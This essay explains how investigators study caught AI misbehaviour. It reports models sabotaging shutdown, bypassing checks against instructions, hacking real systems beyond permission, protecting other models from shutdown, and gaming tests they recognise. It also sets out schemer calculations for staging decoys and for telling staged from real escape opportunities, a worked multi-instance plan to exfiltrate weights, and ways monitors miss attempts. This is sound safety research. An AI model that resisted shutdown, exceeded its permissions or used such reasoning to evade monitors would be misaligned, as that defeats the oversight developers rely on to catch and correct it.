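Investigators usually begin with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind the essay, uses the chain of thought to suggest explanations and then tests them by changing the model's environment. Nobody can check an explanation against the model's true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

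The first test is to rerun the original input with no changes. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different acts, and one transcript cannot show which act was typical. The share of reruns that contain the forbidden act is the base rate. Investigators then change one factor, rerun the case again, and compare the two rates. (Developers also use reruns to build test sets for monitors, but that calls for much more varied changes.)

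Suppose the investigators run each version of the password case 200 times and get these results:

| Version | Runs in which the agent used the password | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30% | 24–37% |
| Instruction forbids passwords found in logs | 52 | 26% | 20–32% |
| File supplied, no score at stake | 54 | 27% | 21–34% |
| Way out closed, folder still open | 8 | 4% | 2–8% |
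| Notice that a person reads every command | 14 | 7% | 4–11% |

The clearer instruction made little difference. The rate fell by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 13-point fall to a 5-point rise, so chance could explain the change. Supplying the file had a similar result. Closing the way out cut the rate by 26 points (95% interval 19 to 33), and the notice about review cut it by 23 (16 to 30). The attempts were apparently directed more at the connection than at the file, which points to a wider aim. If they had been a decoy, they should have continued at about the same rate after the way out was closed and after the notice was added.

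With only 20 runs per version, a base rate of 30% would have an interval of about 15% to 52%, and the investigators could have missed all but the largest effects.

Even with 200 runs, the result could have other explanations. The notice about review may have worked only by reminding the agent of the rules. To check, investigators could put a different notice of the same length in the same place. Removing either of two factors alone may also change nothing, even if removing both would change the behavior. The essay warns about both problems, and about changes that remove only part of the suspected cause. The 200 runs also cover only one moment, and the model may behave differently in another task than it did with this password.

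In a real case from the essay, investigators asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to commit a small change to a software library, but a type checker blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs the model found a way around the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the errors would take to fix. If the model was avoiding effort, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors. The investigators gradually removed errors, and the rate fell smoothly.

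The researchers then tested whether the model knew that its user would object. They let it choose how closely a reviewer would look at its work, expecting it to prefer a limited review if it knew. It showed no such preference. The essay treats this as weak evidence that the model didn't know, since it might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

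Even with good records, a rerun may not match the original. If the model used live outside services, another model may have to imitate their replies, and an imperfect imitation can reveal that the rerun is a test. Anthropic cautions on its Alignment Science blog that a model may behave differently once it recognises an evaluation.

### The shutdown experiments

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish. Many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

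In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested that explanation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version of the test. In the original version, the model had to collect all the problems before it could submit any answers, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the task. It accepted in 7% of runs. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, it accepted in 84%. When they also made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it accepted in 100%.

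Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers added that a newer model would replace this one and that this one would be wiped. The model also complied every time when they went back to the original instructions and asked for the shutdown only after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that exact setting is probably below 0.3%, and with none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%.

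The 7% includes only runs in which the model asked for the next problem immediately. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the model first looked around or tried to save its answers, even if it never touched the shutdown mechanism, so the other 93% is not a rate of sabotage. The model's reasoning also suggested that it often took the warning for part of a puzzle. This idea appeared in 89% of the runs that failed despite the advance warning.

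*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction mattered. But stricter wording did not end the resistance. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. When Google's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test, it worked less well than theirs, which explains part of the difference between the two teams' results. They never tested Grok 4, so their explanation may not hold for it.

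A critic commenting on Google's post made a more basic objection. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model will tend to resist shutdown whenever it has work to finish. A clear enough instruction may outweigh that reasoning in one case without removing it. One of the researchers replied that a goal the user sets, and can also limit, differs importantly from one the model carries from task to task. The researcher thought this experiment gave no evidence that the model had a goal of the second kind.

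Both can be right about the data. The reanalysis shows that unclear priorities caused most of the resistance in this test, at least for three models. It gives little assurance about situations that nobody thought to write an instruction for. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz has since found models protecting other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the team's prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task, yet in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. A conflict with an assigned task does not explain this behavior well.

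### Similar acts, different causes

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic first said the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of three incidents with small edits, it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned tasks, so these were not attempts to escape for good, but the reruns distinguished three causes of similar-looking behaviour.

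Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic resampled that moment, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had already recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission.

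An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome was lucky and weak evidence of restraint. In another test, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone down. Part of the reason it had kept going before was that it had no acceptable way to give up.

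In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the point where the model committed to the plan. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence, so its stated belief was not driving its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet ended the original upload plan, and the model still searched for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of those runs.

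Anthropic also tested a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder came right before its next turn, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The model seemed to continue partly because it had already begun. This complicates any rerun that starts late in a transcript, because the earlier steps may produce some of the behaviour investigators are trying to explain.

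### Asking the model

Investigators can also pause a transcript, insert a question and see how the model answers. This takes little effort, and it can suggest explanations that nobody had considered. The 2026 evidence gives several reasons to check the answers.

Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but during the task it explained them away or ignored them. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, though its internal activations showed weak hints of unspoken doubt.

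How investigators phrased the question also affected the model's answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7%.

Pressing a model can just as easily produce a confession. In 75% of its first answers, Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation. When asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. The follow-up may have uncovered a doubt or suggested the right answer to the model. The rerun with the banner is better evidence because it measured what the model did.

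The internal research model's actions also did not match its stated intentions. In 225 of 300 answers, it wrote that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan.

Self-reports still carry some information. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then trained them to be harmless again. The models rated themselves as more harmful while they were harmful than before or after. However, these models had no evident reason to hide anything, whereas a scheming model would have one.

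Anthropic says researchers have the most experience interpreting chains of thought and follow-up answers, so it trusts these more than reruns or activation readings. Its own retraction is a reason to be more cautious. A model's stated reason is a good source of hypotheses, and investigators should believe it to the extent that it predicts what the model does when they change the facts.

### METR's proposal

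All these tests require access to the model, which outside investigators often lack. On July 28, 2026, eight days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate a model's tendencies after such an incident.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions for investigators. The first group covers which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions and safeguards, and how their reasoning changed along the way. It also covers whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably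 remove the cause.

To answer them, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, recreate the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper study, it suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and sees what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

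The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far less time and access than this. Anthropic has agreed to give METR more of both. METR will investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic staff are allowed to share confidential information with it.

Anthropic's search for causes suggests that the second group of questions is hard to answer. The company tried to find out what had taught Mythos 5 to bend evidence in favour of carrying on. Milder forms of this bias appeared during training but did not become more common, so nothing obviously rewarded them. However, Anthropic had left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure on impossible tasks. It continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises of this kind. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the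 released model. The exercises therefore help, and leaving some out was probably a contributing cause, but Anthropic has still not found a single root cause.

### Decoys

Reruns can expose a mistake or a cheat fairly directly. A decoy is harder to detect, because the model would be choosing its behaviour with the investigators in mind. In their post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that a schemer might stage clumsy attempts to create a false sense of security or draw effort towards the wrong safeguards. They add that a developer could rarely be sure an attempt was real. Clumsiness is weak evidence of a decoy, since they also expect genuine attempts to fall well short of the best available plan.

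They answer that decoys alone achieve nothing. The schemer must at some point make a serious attempt to get the outcome it wants, and the developer can catch that attempt. They add that a decoy is a poor strategy against a developer who allows for decoys.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let s be the chance that a serious attempt succeeds against the present safeguards, s′ the chance after a decoy has misdirected the developer, and q the chance that the developer stops using the model after catching the decoy. For a schemer planning one serious attempt, staging a decoy first pays only if

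(1 − q) × s′ > s.

If a decoy would raise the chance of success from 1% to 5%, it is worth using only when the developer is less than 80% likely to stop. Shlegeris doubts that companies will stop, so the threat of a shutdown may not deter the model much. Keeping s′ close to s protects the developer better. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore advise developers to always keep running their control evaluations, in which a red team attacks the safeguards with the best plans it can find. Developers should add defences against the caught attempt to their defences against these plans.

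The argument has two gaps. A serious attempt gives the developer a chance to catch the model, but the attempt may succeed. And a model that does harm through many small acts of sabotage may never need a serious attempt. Greenblatt and Shlegeris set this threat aside in their post.

A cleverer decoy would also look like an honest mistake. The developer would then have little reason to shut the model down, so q would be small, and it might loosen its safeguards after fixing what it believed was a harmless confusion. The developer should therefore require an innocent explanation to pass the same reruns as a guilty one, and should keep the safeguards that caught the attempt even if it accepts the innocent explanation.

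## Producing variants of the caught attempt

A caught attempt shows the developer one route the model tried. If the developer closes only that route, the model may find another nearby, as OpenAI's agents did within about a day of the repairs in early July. Investigators therefore try to produce many variants of the attempt, both to learn where else the model would act and to get examples for testing and training monitors.

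Security engineers do something similar, called variant analysis. When they find a flaw in a program, they look for others with the same cause before an attacker finds them. Google's records of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, show why this is worth the effort. According to *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023), 17 of the 41 known zero-days from 2022 were variants of flaws already reported. TechTarget reports that eight of the 41 were variants of zero-days exploited in 2020 or 2021, and that variants made up only 25% of zero-days in 2020.

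Beer (2022), of Google's Project Zero, attributes the pattern to attackers taking the easiest route. If a repair blocks one exploit but leaves its cause in place, the attacker has little new work to do. These figures cover only flaws that attackers were caught using, so they don't give the chance that any particular repaired flaw has a variant. The parallel is also limited in practice, because nobody can yet search a model's weights for a tendency to escape the way engineers can search code for a repeated mistake. Investigators mostly have to run the model and watch what it does.

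### Working outwards from the caught case

Redwood Research expects a serious escape attempt to take more than five actions, spread over several instances with different information and permissions. This is partly by design, because a developer can arrange its security so that no instance can escape alone. In Redwood's example, one instance does something bad, another sees it and passes it on, and a third tries to exploit it until a monitor flags the action.

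Suppose the first instance works as a programmer and adds a hidden administrator account to an internal tool. A reviewer reading the tool's code for another job notices the account and records its details in handover notes. An operator, an instance that runs jobs on the company's servers, reads the notes and uses the account to log in to the server that holds the model's weights. The monitor stops it there.

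The investigators first let the operator continue from the point where it was caught. They restore its prompt, files and tools to their state just before the monitor stepped in. This happens in a copy of the environment that has no connection to real systems and contains a dummy file in place of the weights. This time the login succeeds. The operator might then copy the file, create more hidden accounts, or fetch some data it needed for its assigned job and stop. The original record ends at the catch, so the investigators can't tell from it which of these the operator would have done. They repeat the continuation many times and may see several endings.

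The investigators then go back to the reviewer, leaving the hidden account in the code but changing the situation so that the original plan no longer works, for instance by cancelling the operator's job. If the reviewer is still trying to make the attempt succeed, it has to use the account in another way. It might pass the details to an instance that manages backups, which then tries to copy the weights from the backups. This gives the investigators a second attempt with a different participant and target.

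Next they look for the changes that make the reviewer start or stop taking part. For example, they test whether it still passes on the account when a comment in the code calls the account a maintenance account, or when a person also receives the handover notes. Investigators make similar edits when looking for a cause, which requires changing one thing at a time. Here they can combine any edits that produce an attempt, because they want as many different attempts as possible.

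Other instances may have read the same code, and some may have acted on it unnoticed. Others may have ignored the account because they had no use for it. The investigators can edit those instances' inputs to give them a reason to use it.

Finally, the investigators can search tasks outside the original chain. Redwood Research suggests altering some real inputs from deployment to contain a fake opportunity to escape, which takes less work than inventing a whole situation. AI systems can do much of the searching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes OpenAI's auditing agents, which use large amounts of computing power to look for failures in other models. The agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. Auditors like these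 could start their search from a caught attempt.

### Acted and written variants

In all these steps, the deployed model itself acts out the variant. Investigators can instead give the transcript to another model and ask it to write new versions that keep the strategy but change the tasks, tools and targets.

An acted variant is evidence about the deployed model. If the model logs in to a backup server in 60 of 200 runs, the developer knows that it will take that route, and can record its internal activations while it does so. But these runs are slow and require access to the model. After OpenAI locked down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could not have done any. The runs also show only what the model is willing to do while investigators are watching.

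A written variant shows what an escape attempt could look like, though the deployed model may never act that way. Written variants take little effort to write and can cover tools that the company has not installed yet. They are useful for training a monitor that reads transcripts, since the monitor has to recognise a forbidden login regardless of who wrote the example. They can't show how often the deployed model would attempt an escape or what happens inside it when it does. To find out, the investigators can give the model the first half of a written variant and see whether it continues the attempt.

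Both kinds are more useful when each attempt is paired with a harmless example that closely resembles it. Suppose every attempt in a training set includes an administrator logging in to a server, but hardly any of the ordinary work does. A monitor can then score almost perfectly by flagging every administrator login, but in use it will send its human reviewers far more routine maintenance than they can check.

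A contrast pair removes this shortcut. In the innocent version of the operator's case, the server, the account and the command are the same, but the company created the account and told the operator to use it. The monitor can tell the two cases apart only by checking whether anyone gave permission. Another innocent version could keep the hidden account but have the operator report it and go back to its job. Redwood Research suggests such pairs mainly for comparing a model's activations in the guilty and innocent cases, and thinks they might help most when a developer has very few examples.

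### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from variants of a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful answers it has been trained to refuse.

The experiment used six known jailbreak strategies and applied each to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples that a defender would observe. The second tested the defence against the same strategy, and the third tested it against an altered version. For example, one strategy encodes the request. The observed attacks used a Caesar cipher or character codes, and the altered ones used Morse code. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a filter that screened prompts before they reached the model.

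Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, made the variants. It read a successful jailbreak, summarised the strategy, and wrote a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts at this for each strategy. Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using the results:

| Method | How it uses the variants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on them | Largest fall in attack success on both tests |
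| Regex | A model writes text patterns that match them | Over 15-fold fall on the same strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on altered strategies |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five examples most like the new prompt | Lost less on altered strategies than Regex or Embedding |
| Defense prompt | A model writes a protective text to add to each user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered strategies, but gained little from more variants |

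With one observed example per strategy, retraining the filter cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues caution that this is partly because its training included harmless prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

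The researchers also varied the number of variants. For the comparison with no variants, they repeated the observed example until the training set was as large as the one made from 1,000 attempts. Attacks on the retrained filter then succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Both training sets were the same size, so the gain must have come from the differences among the examples.

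The choice of generating model mattered less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut attack success by about 40% for the retrained filter, though success did not fall steadily with model size. The other methods improved very little. In this benchmark, at least, a developer short of time would do better to make more variants than to look for a better model.

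Even the altered attacks used strategies that the filter had been exposed to once. The experiment therefore shows how well a defence generalises from one example to similar attacks, but it doesn't test the defence against a strategy that nobody had observed.

### From jailbreaks to a model's own attempts

Anthropic tested the method on messier data in its report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using its models to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of its filters, split the prompts by date, made variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on those variants. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a harder test than a fixed list of strategies because the later attackers were free to try new tactics, though all the prompts came from one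 testing programme. The figures also don't show how well training on the original prompts alone would have worked.

Anthropic could build the new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although putting it into use could take days. The new classifier also raised more false alarms. On one set of advanced biology questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had started to block biology in general. Anthropic thinks that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would fix this, just as adding innocent twins would.

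*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone who can plant text in the observed examples can corrupt the variants generated from them and the classifier trained on those variants. A misaligned model writes most of the transcript of its escape attempt and could plant such text there, so a developer should check the variants before training anything on them.

These results may not carry over to escape attempts, which differ greatly from jailbreaks. A user writes a jailbreak as a prompt or a short conversation, and the defender can tell whether a variant works by reading the model's answer. In an escape attempt, the model is the attacker and acts over many steps, and whether a variant works depends on the files, accounts and machines around the model. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single failure can cause serious harm,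 as an escape can.

OpenAI came closer to the real problem in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, because its variants came from a model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI had used the Hugging Face incident to design a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when running without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

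Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports this score alongside less favourable evidence from OpenAI's own documentation. In independent tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. A model can evidently pass a test built from one incident and still break the rules in another way. The developer should still keep the old test, since it can show whether the original behaviour has returned. OpenAI already checks new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds of testing.

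### Variants that add little or mislead

A thousand variants can contain very little new information. If the model writing them only renames the server, rewords the handover notes and changes the programmer's task, every variant still has a hidden account, a note and a login. A monitor that catches one will probably catch them all, but may still miss an operator that copies the weights from a backup.

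A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer uses m variants of one attempt to estimate the share of attempts that a monitor catches. If the monitor tends to catch or miss them together, with a correlation of ρ between any two, they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. With ρ at 0.2, 1,000 variants are worth about five, and making more will never raise the figure above five. With ρ at 0.02, the same 1,000 are worth about 48. The developer should therefore spend its effort on making the variants less alike, and count them by the route they take, the permissions they misuse and the instances they involve. Differences in wording are a poor guide.

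Other variants fail because they are no longer escape attempts. The writing model might move the story to a company where operators routinely use the account, so the login is permitted, or it might have the operator ask a person first. If the developer labels such cases as attempts, the monitor learns to flag innocent work. Some models won't write variants at all. Huang and colleagues say that GPT and Claude models refused to write variants of jailbreaks.

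A jailbreak researcher can catch most of these errors by sending the variant to the target model. For a written escape attempt, the developer can run the actions in the sealed copy to see what they would have achieved, but a person must judge whether anyone in the story had allowed them. Acted variants need the same check, because an edit meant to change the opportunity may accidentally grant permission. For example, if the investigators tell the reviewer that the hidden account is for maintenance, the scenario may no longer show a conspiracy, only a colleague sharing a useful login.

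### When the model recognises a staged case

A scheming model has good reason to behave well if it can tell that a variant is staged. It could carry on with its assigned work, or report the hidden account as an honest instance would, and the investigators would learn nothing new about its plans.

Models often notice when they are being tested. In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior at similar moments in real use of Codex, its programming tool. Infobae reports that the share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested ranged from 57.0% to 83.7% in the test and from 4.6% to 23.5% in real use, depending on the model. Every model therefore wrote this at least 2.4 times as often in the test as in real use.

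Models may recognise tests more often than their written suspicions show. Anthropic has also used interpretability tools to look for this awareness during automated behavioural audits. It counts a transcript only if the model internally treats the situation as a test and this shapes a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Even so, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

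Chinese models also have this problem. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

None of these figures measures how often models fake good behaviour. In OpenAI's study, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers call their matching of test and real cases approximate. Cheema complains that Anthropic's documentation barely estimates how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A schemer that had recently failed to escape would probably guess the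 purpose of a staged escape quite easily, and would have a motive to pass.

Redwood Research replies that instances of such a model have to recognise and join real attempts by other instances, often with little information. If they do this reliably, they will probably also join slightly altered copies of a real attempt, but if they refuse anything that might be a copy, they will miss real opportunities. Redwood concludes that making variants is likely to work "to at least some extent".

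The strength of this reply depends on how well the model can tell the copies from the real thing. Suppose it meets k staged opportunities for every real one, and gains g times as much from joining a real attempt as it loses from joining a staged one. Let L be how many times more often the clues in front of it appear in staged cases than in real ones. Joining is then worthwhile only if

L × k < g.

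Let k be 9 and g be 20. If the model learns nothing from the clues, L is 1, and it should join every time, so the investigators get their variants. If the investigators raise k to 30, the model should refuse every time. They then get no variants, but the model also gives up its real attempts.

The model does better if it can tell the cases apart. With the smallest gap consistent with OpenAI's figures, L is about 2.4 when a model suspects a test and about 0.56 when it doesn't. With k at 9, the left side is about 22 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the model should refuse when it is suspicious and join when it isn't. The investigators would then lose many of their variants, but not all. Even the most suspicious model in the study said nothing about a test in 16% of the test cases. If the same were true of staged escapes, and silence meant that the model had no suspicion, a few hundred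 tries would still produce dozens in which it suspected nothing.

Close copies of a real attempt should also be harder to spot than a ready-made test, because most of what the model reads in them is genuine. The model is more likely to notice the parts that investigators add. OpenAI says that models notice badly imitated tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. An environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next. An instance could also detect an edited message by checking signatures like those that some agents used during the Hugging Face attack.

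This makes the continuation after the catch the riskiest variant to stage because everything the operator sees from then on is new. Investigators can reduce the risk by running real software in the sealed copy instead of an imitation. The edits to the reviewer's input are safer because they can be small.

Investigators can also replay the original case in the sealed copy without any edits. Suppose the reviewer passes the hidden account on in 30% of these replays but in only 2% of the runs where the operator's job has been cancelled. The sealed copy is evidently convincing enough, so either the reviewer saw no other use for the account, or something about the cancellation looked false. They can then remove the operator in a different way, for example by giving it a long job on another server. If the rate goes back up, the wording of the cancellation may have shown the reviewer that the case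 was staged.

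## Testing and retraining the monitors, and whether to retrain the model

A caught attempt gives the developer the first real test of its safeguards. Before the catch, the developer could only test them against attacks invented by a red team, and it had to assume that the model would choose the best plan available. Redwood Research suggests using the real attempt to check which safeguards worked and to plan new ones on less pessimistic assumptions. The developer can then use variants of the attempt to measure how well each monitor works and to train better monitors. Deciding whether to train the model that made the attempt is harder.

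### Replaying the case through every safeguard

The developer first tests each monitor on the original escape attempt. It shows the monitor the recorded actions in order, with only the information the monitor would have had at the time, and notes the first action the monitor flags. This is enough for a monitor that only reads the actions. A safeguard that blocks actions changes what happens next, so the developer also has to restart the model from the point where the action was blocked, in a sealed copy of the environment, and see what it does instead.

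Anthropic replayed three of the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been running without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. The company tested classifiers that block hacking, "auto mode", which checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. The results differed widely between incidents:

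| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions |

The hacking classifiers did best, partly because they flag hacking of any kind. On the full transcripts they fired within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything wrong, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even with the instructions left out, as in the table, they flagged many steps from before the models reached the internet. They would have stopped these incidents along with much legitimate security testing, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. A developer should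 therefore also test monitors on runs of the same task in which the model did nothing wrong.

How well auto mode worked depended on what the model did after a block. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by a slightly different route, and auto mode blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. The internal research model rarely continued after a block, but auto mode seldom blocked it, possibly because its attack looked like the permitted exercise.

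The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim, in its reasoning, that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the internal research model's case, which it caught only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review any case that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

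A safeguard can also trigger too late. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The alert that started OpenAI's response came about eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face server, from a tool that had detected unusual identity-related calls in OpenAI's own systems.

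OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought but did not run them on this evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tried.

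The claim about paging needs some caution. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour. If the replayed monitors included those improvements, it tested them on the same case it had used to tune them.

An alert also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The replay should therefore record when each safeguard first had enough information to fire, when it fired, and when a person responded. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

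### One weak layer or several strong ones

The replay can also show how close the attempt came to success. The developer switches off the safeguard that made the catch, reruns the model in the sealed copy, and sees whether anything else stops the attempt. In the earlier example of the hidden administrator account, a monitor stopped the operator as it logged in to the server holding the weights. With that monitor off, the server might still block the transfer because the file is so large, which would mean a second safeguard was protecting the weights. If the transfer succeeds, the developer was relying on that monitor alone.

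Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three, but if they all miss the same attempts because the same trick defeats them, 10% still get through. At OpenAI, the limits on internet access and on communication between agents both failed once agents learned to misuse Artifactory. OpenAI now calls for several independent controls for each security goal and is restricting network access separately for the sandbox and for the whole cluster.

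Redwood Research gives an example of how this judgement changes the overall risk. A developer initially estimates a 25% chance that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would escape at some point, so the risk of escape is 2.5%. It then catches an attempt and becomes certain that the model is scheming. But the replay shows that several safeguards independently prevented the escape, and the developer strengthens them further, so it lowers the 10% estimate to 2%. The overall risk is now 2%, slightly less than before the catch.

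The numbers are invented, and the favorable result depends on the replay. If a single weak safeguard had stopped the attempt and the 10% estimate had stayed the same, the risk would have quadrupled. Redwood Research thinks a developer that discovers an attempt came so close to succeeding can confidently decide to shut the model down.

### Measuring recall on the variants

One case can't show how often a monitor works, so the developer also tests it on the variants. A monitor gives each case a suspicion score, and any case above a chosen threshold goes to a person for review. Lowering the threshold catches more attempts but also raises more false alarms. A monitor that flags every case has perfect recall but is useless, because a person still has to review everything.

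To compare monitors fairly, the developer sets each one's threshold so that it flags the same share of ordinary innocent work, say 1%, and then counts how many of the variants it flags. The developer should score the innocent examples from the contrast pairs separately. These are much harder to classify than ordinary work, so they test whether a monitor has learned the right distinction but can't be used to estimate how many alarms a reviewer will get.

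Setting a strict threshold requires many examples of innocent work. If reviewers can read only 0.1% of cases, a threshold based on 1,000 innocent cases depends on the single most suspicious one, while a threshold based on 100,000 depends on the 100 most suspicious.

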